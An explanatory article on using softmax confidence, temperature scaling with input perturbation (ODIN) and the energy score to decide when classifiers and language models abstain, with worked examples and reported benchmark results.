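# Softmax and energy confidence scores as triggers for abstention, and what they miss

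## What does it mean for a classifier to abstain when its score is low?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat", "dog" or "bird" for a photograph. Ordinarily it returns a class for every input, however odd or difficult. With abstention, also called the reject option or selective classification, the system can instead give no answer or pass the case to a person. It usually abstains when a score computed from the classifier's own outputs falls below a threshold.

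Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived the best possible rule for when a pattern-recognition system should abstain, and Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, applied the approach to deep networks. Two common scores are softmax confidence and the energy score. Both need only an ordinary trained network, so they take little extra compute. Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, timed an image classifier at 0.268 milliseconds per image, and computing a combination of several scores added only 0.008 milliseconds.

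### From an input to a decision

Take a network that sorts photographs into cat, dog and bird. Its last layer produces one raw number per class. These numbers are the logits, and they can take any value. Suppose that for one photograph they are 2 for cat, 1 for dog and −1 for bird. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum:

p(class k) = exp(logit k) / sum over all classes j of exp(logit j)

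The three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 0.37, which add up to 10.48. The probabilities are therefore 0.705 for cat, 0.259 for dog and 0.035 for bird, so the network predicts "cat".

Training gives these numbers their meaning. For each training example, the procedure computes the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability on the labelled class, and then adjusts the network's weights to reduce it. The loss here is 0.35 if the label is "cat" and 1.35 if it is "dog". With the label "cat", the slope of the loss is 0.705 − 1 = −0.295 for the cat logit, and 0.259 and 0.035 for the other two, so the adjustment raises the cat logit and lowers the others. The slopes shrink as the probability of "cat" approaches 1, but they never reach zero, because no finite logits give a probability of exactly 1.

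Suppose that the training set holds many near-identical photographs, 70% labelled "cat" and 30% labelled "dog". Predicting probabilities of 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog gives an average cross-entropy loss of 0.61, compared with 0.69 for an even split and 0.93 for a confident 0.95 on cat. The loss is smallest when the probabilities match the label frequencies because cross-entropy is a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that only the true distribution of labels minimises it (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026, *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*). In the ideal case, softmax probabilities therefore estimate how often each label occurs with similar inputs.

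The simplest score is the softmax confidence, which is the largest of the probabilities. For the first photograph it is 0.705, so with a threshold of 0.8 the system abstains. A second photograph with logits 5, 1 and −1 has a softmax confidence of 0.98, so the system answers "cat". Other scores can be compared with a threshold in the same way. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) calls this arrangement a dependent rejector, in contrast to a separate model that screens inputs before they reach the classifier. A dependent rejector is easy to add to an existing network, but it can be no better than the score it uses.

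### Chow's rule

The threshold of 0.8 can be chosen by weighing the loss from an abstention against the loss from an error. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) assigns a loss of 0 to a correct answer, 1 to an error and c to an abstention, for any number of classes. If the likeliest class has a true probability of p, answering with that class has an expected loss of 1 − p, while abstaining has a loss of c. Abstaining is better when 1 − p is greater than c, so Chow's rule is to abstain when p is below 1 − c.

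With c = 0.2, the loss from abstaining is a fifth of the loss from an error, and the threshold is 0.8. If the softmax probabilities above are correct, answering on the first photograph has an expected loss of 0.295, so the system should abstain. Answering on the second has an expected loss of 0.02, so the system should answer. The decision depends only on which side of the threshold p lies. As Charoenphakdee and colleagues point out, learning that p exceeds 0.88 or 0.96 would not change it. With three classes, the most likely one always has a probability of at least 1/3, so a system with c above 2/3 would never abstain.

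When some errors are worse than others, the rule takes a more general form. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) states it as abstaining when the expected loss of the best available answer exceeds the loss assigned to abstaining. Suppose a lesion has a 5% chance of being malignant, a missed cancer has a loss of 10, and a false alarm has a loss of 1. The expected loss is then 0.5 for answering "benign" and 0.95 for answering "malignant". If abstaining has a loss of 0.2, the classifier should refer the case to a doctor, even though "benign" has a probability of 0.95.

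Such costs can be hard to specify. Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of an autopilot disengaging. One can instead fix a tolerable error rate and answer as many cases as possible, or fix the share of cases to answer and minimize the error among them. Franc and colleagues proved that all of these formulations lead to the same kind of strategy, which is to abstain when the expected loss is above a cut-off (with a random choice for cases exactly at the cut-off, where needed). A threshold is therefore the right form for the rule, but this result doesn't establish that a classifier's confidence score is the right number to compare with it.

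Chow's rule assumes that the probabilities are correct, but softmax probabilities usually aren't. On 1,000 images held out from training, Gogulapati's network had an average softmax confidence of 0.981 and an accuracy of 92.4%. If a network gives 0.85 to a class whose true probability is 0.75, it answers under the rule with c = 0.2, for an expected loss of 0.25, when abstaining would have resulted in a loss of 0.2. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls exact knowledge of the probabilities impossible in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Geifman and El-Yaniv don't treat the score as a probability and only require it to rank inputs well, with riskier inputs scoring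 lower. A user can then choose the threshold from labelled examples.

The rule also assumes that each input has a single right answer, since it counts any mismatch with the label as an error, and ranking doesn't remove this assumption. In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) show how misleading this assumption can be. They used part of ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged whether the first sentence in each pair implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. They constructed an ideal predictor whose probabilities were exactly the shares of the votes. Its accuracy was perfect because its top choice always matched the majority label, the most common vote, but its confidence was often well below 1 because people had disagreed. The standard measure of calibration, which averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, gave this predictor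 an error of 0.25, worse than the 0.14 for an ordinary language model trained for the task.

### Coverage and error

A higher threshold makes the system answer fewer cases and, if the score is any good, get a smaller share of them wrong. The share of cases it answers is called coverage, and the relevant error rate, called selective risk, is measured only on those cases.

Gogulapati trained a standard image network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and ranked the 10,000 test images by the network's softmax confidence. The first three columns below give the results, and the last two are calculated from them.

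| Coverage | Errors among answers | Error rate | Correct answers withheld | Total cost at c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 708 | 7.08% | 0 | 708 |
| 90% | 283 | 3.14% | 575 | 483 |
| 80% | 98 | 1.23% | 1,390 | 498 |
| 70% | 43 | 0.61% | 2,335 | 643 |
| 50% | 8 | 0.16% | 4,300 | 1,008 |

Each additional thousand abstentions removes far fewer errors, with the first thousand removing 425, the next 185, and the third 55. Even in the first thousand, most of the withheld predictions would have been correct. The best stopping point depends on the penalty c for each abstention. Of these five settings, 90% coverage gives the lowest total penalty at c = 0.2, and 70% does at c = 0.05. These figures come from a single training run, so retraining the network would change the exact counts.

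The labels of new cases aren't known in deployment, so the threshold has to be chosen using a labelled sample set aside beforehand. Geifman and El-Yaniv choose a threshold that keeps the error rate on such a sample, plus a statistical margin, within a target. On ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, they could guarantee a 2% error rate with probability 99.9% while answering almost 60% of cases, counting an answer as correct if the true class was among the network's top five. The margin is larger when there are fewer labels. With a 5% target, Gogulapati's softmax threshold let the classifier answer 84.8% of the test images when it was set using 1,000 labelled images, and 70.8% when it was set using 250. Neither guarantee holds if the new cases come from a different source than the sample.

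### AUROC and FPR95

Researchers often want to evaluate a score without first choosing a threshold. To do this, they measure how well it separates two groups of inputs that it ought to separate. Here are invented scores for 20 inputs from the same source as the training data (in-distribution) and 5 from a different source (out-of-distribution).

| Score | Familiar inputs | Unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|
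| 0.98 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.40 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 1 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen familiar input scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, with ties counting as half. The 20 familiar and 5 unfamiliar inputs here form 100 such pairs. The unfamiliar input at 0.95 has 10 familiar ones above it, the input at 0.80 has 16, the inputs at 0.60 and 0.50 have 19 each, and the input at 0.30 has all 20. That makes 84 pairs in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.84. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

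FPR95, the false positive rate at 95%, is measured at a single threshold, the one that accepts 95% of the familiar inputs. It is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the system wrongly accepts at that threshold, so lower is better. A threshold of 0.75 accepts 19 of the 20 familiar inputs. It also accepts two of the five unfamiliar ones, those scoring 0.95 and 0.80, so the FPR95 is 40%.

FPR95 depends heavily on the few lowest-scoring familiar inputs. If one of the three familiar inputs scoring 0.75 dropped to 0.40, the threshold would have to drop too, and FPR95 would double to 80%. AUROC would fall only from 0.84 to 0.82.

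Neither measure necessarily reflects how familiar an input is. AUROC measures how well a score detects errors when the two groups compared are correct and wrong predictions, and Gogulapati's softmax confidence reached 0.923 on that task. A reported AUROC is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which groups it compares. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed softmax confidence as the baseline for detecting both errors and out-of-distribution inputs, but treated these as two separate problems.

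### Error, novelty and disagreement

A low score could mean that the prediction is likely to be wrong, that the input is unlike the training data, or that people would disagree about the answer. Work on the reject option has long distinguished the first two. Hendrickx and colleagues separate ambiguity rejection, for regions where the model cannot recover the right relation between input and label, from novelty rejection, for inputs too dissimilar to the training examples. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) makes the same distinction. Disagreement is harder to place in this scheme. It would count as ambiguity if similar inputs had different labels in the training data, but a dataset that keeps only majority labels may have removed those differences.

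A classifier can be likely to make an error even when the input resembles its training data and people agree on the label. For example, suppose a digit classifier's only input is the amount of ink on the page. A 6 and a 9 use about the same amount, so on a neatly written 6 the classifier does little better than guessing between the two. The training set contains many such 6s, and every human reader would label this one a 6. The problem is that the model uses only the amount of ink, so more data of the same kind would not fix it.

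A classifier that abstains on everything new can discard correct answers. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier of apes and bears that meets a breed of ape missing from its training set. It may well answer "ape", which people would accept as correct. A photograph of a house number is just as new to the classifier, but neither of its two answers can be right. Jaeger and colleagues therefore separate the "failure label", which marks whether the classifier erred, from the "outlier label", which marks whether the input came from elsewhere. They object that much research claims to detect failures but tests only whether outliers are detected. Researchers also disagree about what counts as novel. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and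 colleagues, 2021) describes the target as inputs so different in meaning that the model should not label them, which would exclude the new ape.

People can also disagree about an ordinary input that the classifier labels correctly by the dataset's standard. For example, 60 of 100 people might vote "implies" for a pair of sentences while 40 vote "neither". The pair resembles thousands of others in the training set, and a network trained on majority labels predicts "implies", which matches the recorded label. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) treats this disagreement as a separate quantity and measures it by the entropy of the votes, which is zero when everyone agrees and largest when the votes split evenly.

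How much this differs from error depends on what counts as an error. Tao and colleagues contrast the voted label with a label drawn at random from the annotators' answers. If predictions are scored against a randomly drawn answer, "implies" is wrong 40% of the time. Under Chow's rule with c = 0.2, the classifier then abstains, because 0.6 is below the threshold of 1 − c = 0.8. If they are scored against the voted label, the probability of "implies" may be close to 1, and the classifier answers under the same rule.

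The distinction matters in practice because abstaining helps in different ways. Any competent reader can correct the misread six. Sending the 60/40 pair to one person only replaces the network's choice with that person's, and the disagreement stays hidden unless several people are asked. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) uses separate scores and thresholds for error and novelty. The system first checks whether the input is familiar, then whether its predicted label can be trusted. The 60/40 pair could pass both checks. The following sections test which of the three conditions lowers a given score, beginning with softmax confidence.

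## How do softmax confidence, temperature and input perturbation work, and how well?

In 2016 Hendrycks and Gimpel tested whether softmax confidence could detect errors and, separately, unfamiliar inputs. They used image, text and speech networks with no special training for either task.

The table gives some of their results for errors. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but harder, with 100 classes.

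| Task | Error rate | AUROC, correct against wrong | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 1.7% | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 5.0% | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-100) | 20.7% | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 11.9% | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Newsgroup posts, by topic | 7.3% | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Parts of speech in newspaper text | 3.7% | 0.96 | 0.71 |
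| Parts of speech in tweets | 12.6% | 0.89 | 0.69 |

On MNIST the AUROC was 0.97, even though the errors had an average confidence of 0.86, because the correct predictions had confidences even closer to 1. Someone who took the probabilities at face value and abstained below 0.8 would accept more than a quarter of those errors, since otherwise their average could not be so high.

Hendrycks and Gimpel use the last column to warn that softmax probabilities are misleading on their own. The column is weaker evidence than it looks, because even a perfectly calibrated classifier is wrong on a tenth of the cases where its confidence is 0.9, so its errors can also have a high average confidence. Their noise test is stronger evidence, because the MNIST network's average confidence was 0.91 on images of random Gaussian noise, which show no digit. They attribute this to the exponential in the softmax,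 which turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities. With ten classes, a lead of about 4.5 over every other logit is enough to give a confidence of 0.91.

Even so, softmax confidence separated the noise from real digits with an AUROC of 0.90. It also did well on photographs of scenes, with an AUROC of 0.95 for the CIFAR-10 network and 0.91 for the CIFAR-100 network. It did worse on unfamiliar inputs that resembled the training data. The digit network gave letters in printed typefaces an average confidence of 0.92, and the AUROC was 0.85. For a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text, the AUROC was 0.80 on tweets and only 0.61 on blog posts, which are closer to newspaper style.

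As with Gogulapati's network, many of the low-scoring predictions were correct. Hendrycks and Gimpel also measured precision, the share of flagged predictions that are errors. Averaged over thresholds, precision was about 48% on MNIST, compared with 1.7% for random flagging.

### ODIN

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, set out to improve on the baseline for unfamiliar images. Their method, ODIN (Out-of-DIstribution detector for Neural networks), leaves the trained network as it is and changes how the score is computed:

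1. Run the image through the network, divide all the logits by a temperature T, often 1,000, and apply the softmax. Note the top class.
2. Work out, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the probability of that class. Move every pixel value by the same small amount ε in the direction that increases it.
3. Run the altered image through the network, divide the logits by T again, and take the largest probability as the score.
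4. Treat the image as unfamiliar if the score does not exceed the threshold.

The class prediction still comes from the original image. In symbols, with p(x; T) for the top probability at temperature T, the second step replaces the image x with

x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of log p(x; T) with respect to x)

The idea of input perturbation comes from adversarial examples, where an attacker changes an image slightly so that the network misclassifies it. ODIN makes the same kind of change in the opposite direction. It needs no label because it always raises the score of the class that the network already predicts.

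The perturbation raises every image's score, so it helps only if some scores rise more than others. For small ε, the logarithm of the score rises by roughly ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient, so images with steeper gradients gain more. Suppose two images both have a score of 0.80 at T = 1, and the absolute values of their gradients sum to 50 and 10. With ε = 0.0014, the first score rises to 0.858 and the second to 0.811, so a threshold of 0.83 now separates them. Liang and colleagues found that familiar images tended to have steeper gradients than unfamiliar ones with the same score. They observed this in the networks and datasets they tried, but did not prove that it holds elsewhere. Detection also got worse when ε was too large.

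### What a large temperature does

At T = 1,000 the probabilities are all nearly equal, so it may seem odd that they carry any information. An approximation shows what is left. Write d for the difference between the top logit and the logit of a given class. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by the top exponential gives

p(x; T) = 1 / sum over all classes of exp(−d/T)

When T is much larger than the differences, exp(−d/T) is close to 1 − d/T. With K classes, and G for the gap between the top logit and the average of the others, the sum becomes K − (K − 1)G/T. To first order, then,

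p(x; T) ≈ 1/K + (K − 1)G / (K²T)

K and T are the same for every image. Ranking images by this score is therefore the same as ranking them by G.

Here are three invented photographs, with logits for cat, dog and bird in that order.

| | Photograph A | Photograph B | Photograph C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | 5, 3, −4 | 5, 2.3, 2.3 | 5, 5, −4 |
| Softmax confidence, T = 1 | 0.881 | 0.882 | 0.500 |
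| Softmax confidence, T = 2 | 0.725 | 0.659 | 0.497 |
| Softmax confidence, T = 1,000 | 0.33456 | 0.33393 | 0.33433 |
| Top logit minus average of the others | 5.5 | 2.7 | 4.5 |

A and B have almost the same softmax confidence at T = 1, with B's very slightly higher. At T = 1,000, A's is higher because its gap is twice as large. Softmax confidence at T = 1 depends mostly on the closest competitors, since the exponential makes the contribution of a distant class like A's "bird" negligible. With a large T, every class affects the comparison.

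This helps if the logits below the largest are spread out for familiar images and bunched together for unfamiliar ones. Liang and colleagues show one such pair. For a CIFAR-10 photograph of a dog, the logit for "cat" was close to the largest, while those for vehicles were far below. For an image from another dataset, one logit was large and the rest were bunched together. A network that learns what dogs look like also learns that they look more like cats than like trucks, and an image from outside its classes may not produce a similar spread of logits.

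They also explain why T has to be so large. The next term in their approximation subtracts the average squared difference divided by 2T, which penalizes images whose other logits are widely spread, as those of familiar images tend to be. At T = 10, this takes about 2.1 off A's gap of 5.5 and 0.4 off B's gap of 2.7. At T = 1,000, the reductions are 0.02 and 0.004. In their experiments, raising T above about 100 made little difference.

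A large T makes the score less sensitive to a tie between two classes, as long as the remaining classes are far behind. The network is split evenly between cat and dog on photograph C, so anyone using abstention to catch close calls would want C flagged first. C is flagged first at T = 1, but at T = 1,000 it scores higher than B. ODIN's score can still help identify errors despite this drawback. When Liang and colleagues set the threshold to accept 80% of the CIFAR-10 test images, one network was right on up to 98.5% of the accepted images and about 82% of the rejected ones. But the arithmetic gives no reason to expect the score to be good at finding ties.

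In *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025) use the gap G directly as a score called LogitGap, which requires no temperature and no second pass through the network. They noticed that the lowest logits overlap heavily between familiar and unfamiliar images, so in practice they average over only the highest N logits, where N is by default a fifth of the number of classes. The choice of N affects the ranking. With N = 2, the score is the top logit's lead over the runner-up, which is 2 for photograph A, 2.7 for B and 0 for C, so B again ranks first and C, where the top two are tied, ranks last.

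The temperature used for calibration enters the formula in the same place but has a different purpose. It is meant to make the probabilities match how often the predictions are right, so engineers fit it to labelled, familiar examples by minimising the cross-entropy loss. The adjustment is usually mild. A temperature of 1,000 would ruin calibration, since the confidence would be about 1/3 on every photograph in the table and Chow's rule with a threshold of 0.8 would reject them all. Calibration can even sharpen the probabilities, whereas a temperature of 1,000 flattens them. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2022), in *Which Models Are Innately Best at Uncertainty Estimation?*, examined 484 image classifiers trained on ImageNet and found that fitting a calibration temperature usually improved the ranking of correct predictions above errors. The classifiers that gained tended to have a fitted temperature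 below 1, which sharpens the probabilities. No fixed temperature prevents a ReLU network from becoming almost certain about inputs far enough from its training data.

### ODIN's results, and how it was tuned

The headline result came from a DenseNet, a type of image network, trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on unfamiliar images, which were small crops from TinyImageNet, a collection with 200 classes. ODIN reduced FPR95 from 34.7% with plain softmax confidence to 4.3%. The relative improvement was smaller in other tests. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on shrunken TinyImageNet images, FPR95 fell from 82.2% to 44.3%. For a Wide ResNet, another common design, trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on the crops, it fell from 38.9% to 23.4%.

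ODIN hardly helped when the unfamiliar images were close to the familiar ones. Liang and colleagues trained a DenseNet on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and used the other 20 as unfamiliar. ODIN lowered FPR95 from 84.1% to 81.1%. In one of their examples, the network produced very similar logits for a red pepper, which was not among the training classes, and an apple, which was, so no function of the logits could have separated them well. The best settings on this task were T = 1 and ε = 0.0002, which is almost the same as switching ODIN off.

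Liang and colleagues tuned the temperature and the perturbation size ε separately for each unfamiliar dataset. They set aside 1,000 of its images, tried ten temperatures from 1 to 1,000 and 21 values of ε from 0 to 0.004, and kept the combination with the lowest FPR95. They then reported results on the remaining images from the same dataset. A deployed system can't be tuned this way, because nobody knows in advance which unfamiliar inputs it will receive.

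Liang and colleagues anticipated the objection and tested how well the settings transfer. For the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, tuning on Gaussian noise gave the same FPR95 on the TinyImageNet crops, 4.3%, as tuning on the crops themselves. The worst choice of tuning set raised it only to 6.6%, although on the shrunken TinyImageNet images the worst choice raised it from 7.5% to 14.9%. This is a fairly good defence for CIFAR-10, the only training set in this check. The CIFAR-100 settings are less reassuring, because the best temperature for the DenseNet was 1,000 for photographs and 1 for noise, so tuning on noise would have produced a quite different detector.

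### Tuning without unfamiliar data

In *Generalized ODIN*, Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020) argued that the space of unfamiliar inputs is too large for any sample to cover, and that choosing a sample can bias the detector towards it. They therefore tuned the detector without unfamiliar images. They fixed T at 1,000 because ODIN's gains level off at high temperatures. To choose the perturbation size ε, they tried six values on held-out familiar images and kept the one that raised their total score the most. This relies on the earlier observation that the perturbation raises familiar scores more than unfamiliar ones, so a step that raises familiar scores a lot should also widen the difference.

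They also proposed changing the network, because a classifier's probabilities assume that the input belongs to one of its classes. Suppose the probability that an image is familiar is 0.1, and the probability that it is both familiar and a cat is 0.09. The probability of "cat", given that the image is familiar, is then 0.09/0.1 = 0.9. A classifier that reports only the 0.9 looks confident about an image that probably doesn't belong to any of its classes.

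Hsu and colleagues therefore built each logit as a fraction. The numerator measures how well the image matches the class. The denominator is a single number that the network computes from the image, so it works like a temperature that varies with the input. Training uses the ordinary cross-entropy loss on familiar images. At test time the system drops the denominator and uses the largest numerator as its score. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the loss forces the two parts to behave like the two probabilities in the example, but they hoped the structure would encourage it.

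The table compares FPR95, in percent, for DenseNets. LSUN contains images of scenes, and SVHN contains house numbers photographed from the street.

| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | Softmax confidence | ODIN, tuned on them | ODIN, no unfamiliar data | Learned denominator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet, shrunken | 52.6 | 7.6 | 48.1 | 4.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN, shrunken | 43.7 | 3.8 | 40.8 | 2.4 |
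| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 59.5 | 13.8 | 51.3 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet, shrunken | 77.7 | 57.4 | 40.6 | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN, shrunken | 76.3 | 58.8 | 36.0 | 6.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 81.1 | 29.4 | 64.7 | 23.0 |

Without the tuning, ODIN lost nearly all of its advantage over plain softmax confidence on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the version without unfamiliar data did better on two of the three datasets. Hsu and colleagues took the tuned figures from an earlier paper that used the same network design, so some of the differences may come from separately trained networks. The learned denominator did best throughout, but it requires training a new network, so it can't simply be added to an existing classifier. It also lowered the DenseNet's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 77.0% to 75.9%.

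ODIN has done worse in later comparisons. Liang, Hou and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and averaged FPR95 over six unfamiliar datasets. The average was 37.2% for softmax confidence, 34.9% for LogitGap and 63.8% for ODIN. A very large T ranks images in the same order as the full gap, so a large T alone can't explain why ODIN did so much worse than LogitGap unless dropping the lowest logits makes a great difference. The perturbation may be responsible, but the comparison doesn't separate its effect from that of temperature. LogitGap's gains are modest. With CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, and ImageNet as the familiar data, it lowered the average FPR95 on three difficult datasets from 78.8% to 75.2%, which means about three quarters of the unfamiliar images were still accepted.

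How well these scores work also depends on why an image is unfamiliar. Hsu and colleagues trained a network on photographs from half of the 345 classes in the DomainNet collection, then tested it on sketches of the same classes and on photographs of the classes it had never seen. On the sketches, the AUROC was 0.755 for softmax confidence and 0.807 for ODIN without tuning on unfamiliar data. On the new classes, it was 0.751 for softmax confidence, 0.699 for ODIN and 0.698 for the learned denominator. ODIN therefore improved detection of sketches, which the network may well classify correctly, but worsened it for new classes, where abstaining is more necessary because every answer is an error.

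The step size ε also affects how ODIN's score relates to the instability of a detector's verdicts, which ODIN's designers weren't trying to control. A detector fitted to a different sample of training examples might judge some inputs differently. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling*, measured this instability by refitting a simple distance-based detector 200 times on resampled training examples and recording how much its score for each input varied. They then checked whether 11 standard scores, including ODIN, flag the inputs with large variation. Mostly they do the opposite. With T = 1,000 and no perturbation, the rank correlation between ODIN's suspicion and the instability was −0.273 on CIFAR-100 and −0.221 on ImageNet, so the images that ODIN scored as more suspicious tended to have more reproducible verdicts.

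A larger step weakened the correlation between the score and instability. When ε rose from the published 0.0014 to 0.004, the largest value in the original search, the correlation went from −0.179 to −0.142 on CIFAR-100 and from −0.087 to +0.002 on ImageNet. Users choose ε for detection, but it also affects whether the score correlates with instability. The score was not a useful indicator of instability at any setting. Lee and Kang measured the instability of their own distance-based detector, not of ODIN, and they note that a reproducible verdict can still be wrong.

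Softmax confidence had the same defect. When Lee and Kang used it to abstain on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the verdicts on the remaining inputs were about 2% more unstable than after abstaining at random. On a set of skin-lesion images with very unequal class sizes, the verdicts were 7% more stable. The ranking of the scores almost exactly reversed when Lee and Kang judged them by how well they caught classification errors. Softmax confidence can therefore be among the best scores for catching errors, which is its strongest use, even where it is worse than random abstention for stability.

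### Predicting errors in newer models

A confidence score is useful for catching errors if it is higher for correct predictions than for wrong ones, whether or not it is well calibrated. Galil and colleagues give the example of two stock-market classifiers. One is right 95% of the time and always gives a confidence of 0.95, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its score is useless for deciding when to abstain. The other is right only 40% of the time, but its confidence is 0.6 whenever it is right and 0.4 whenever it is wrong, so an investor who acts only on scores above 0.5 never makes a mistake.

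Real image classifiers differed in the same way. Across all 484, Galil and colleagues found almost no correlation between accuracy and how well a classifier ranked its errors, measured by AUROC. Within a single family of designs the correlation was often strong, but it could be positive or negative. EfficientNet-V2-XL, a large network, could not get above 95% accuracy on the cases it answered, however many it declined. A less accurate vision transformer passed 95% whenever it answered fewer than half of the cases. Someone choosing a classifier for use with abstention should therefore compare error rates at the coverage they need.

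Language models can be scored in a similar way when they answer multiple-choice questions. The model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax turns these into probabilities for the next token. In *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) asked 14 chat models to reply with the letter of the right answer, and used the probability of the letter each model chose as its softmax confidence. They tested two wordings of the instructions on five sets of questions, covering school science, common sense, general knowledge and popular misconceptions.

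| Model | Accuracy | AUROC, correct against wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.1% | 0.518 |
| Llama 2 70B | 58.3% | 0.694 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.3% | 0.757 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69.0% | 0.616 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 0.817 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 0.855 |

Most of the models were clearly overconfident, and the more accurate ones were no better calibrated. The correlation between accuracy and calibration error was −0.21, which with 14 models is indistinguishable from zero. But more accurate models were much better at ranking their right answers above their wrong ones, with a correlation of 0.83. Plaut and colleagues inferred that error prediction would keep improving as models did, while calibration would not. The relation between accuracy and ranking is loose, since Mixtral was slightly more accurate than GPT-3.5 Turbo but far worse at ranking. All of these models are now old, and a trend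 across one group of models can disappear in another, as happened with the image classifiers.

Plaut and colleagues also tested abstention. A right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost c points, and declining to answer earned nothing. If the probabilities could be trusted, a model should answer whenever its confidence exceeds c/(1 + c), which is 0.5 for c = 1 and 0.67 for c = 2. Because the models were overconfident, the researchers instead chose the threshold using only 20 questions with known answers. Abstaining still raised scores substantially compared with always answering. They used multiple-choice questions because each has exactly one correct answer. The experiment therefore shows that confidence is lower when a model is likely to choose the wrong answer, but it doesn't test confidence on questions that people would answer differently.

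*When are likely answers right?* (Zenn and Geiping, 2026) extends this to longer answers, testing models from the Qwen and Olmo families on mathematics, science, medicine, programming and instruction-following. It uses the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, instead of the probability of a single letter. Among models trained further after the initial stage of predicting text, more probable answers were mostly more likely to be correct when compared across the questions in a dataset. The relation was strongest in mathematics. It was also stronger where a model was more accurate, which agrees with the pattern in the older chat models.

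The exceptions came mainly from base models, which have had only the initial training. On a test of following formatting instructions, their more probable answers were more often wrong. Zenn and Geiping suggest that these models may have seen few examples of instructions, so a likely continuation can fail to follow the instructions.

When several answers to the same question were sampled, the more probable answer was also not reliably the better one, and the correlations were often weak or scattered evenly around zero. Settings that made a model produce more probable answers did not reliably make it more accurate either. A threshold on probability can therefore help decide which questions to hand to a person, but it is a poor way to choose among a model's attempts at one question. The largest models in the study had about 8 billion parameters, and the main experiments used no extended reasoning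 stage, so the results may not carry over to the much larger systems in wide use.

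## What does the energy score measure?

Softmax confidence depends only on the differences between logits. Adding 5 to every logit multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels when the softmax divides by their sum. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that also depends on the overall level of the logits:

E(x) = −T log( sum over all classes k of exp(logit k / T) )

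With T = 1, the recommended setting, the energy is minus the logarithm of the sum in the softmax. For the photograph with logits 2, 1 and −1, that sum was 10.48, so the energy is −2.35. The energy should be low for inputs like the training data and high for unfamiliar ones, so the detector accepts an input when −E is above a threshold. Engineers can set the threshold using familiar inputs alone, for example by choosing a value at which the detector accepts 95% of them. Unlike ODIN, the method needs no second pass through the network and no tuning.

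### How energy differs from softmax confidence

With T = 1, taking the logarithm of the softmax confidence gives

log(softmax confidence) = E(x) + largest logit

Here are three invented sets of logits.

| Logits | Softmax confidence | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 5 | 0.987 | −10.01 |
| 5, 0, 0 | 0.987 | −5.01 |
| 5, 5, 0 | 0.498 | −5.70 |

The first two have the same softmax confidence because their logits differ by the same amounts. A threshold of 7 on −E accepts the first and rejects the second.

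Two classes tie in the third row. Its softmax confidence is much lower than the second row's, but its energy is also lower, so it counts as more familiar by the energy score. This happens because −E equals the largest logit plus an amount that is zero when one class has all the probability and 0.69 when two classes split it equally. A competing class with a high logit therefore lowers softmax confidence but raises −E.

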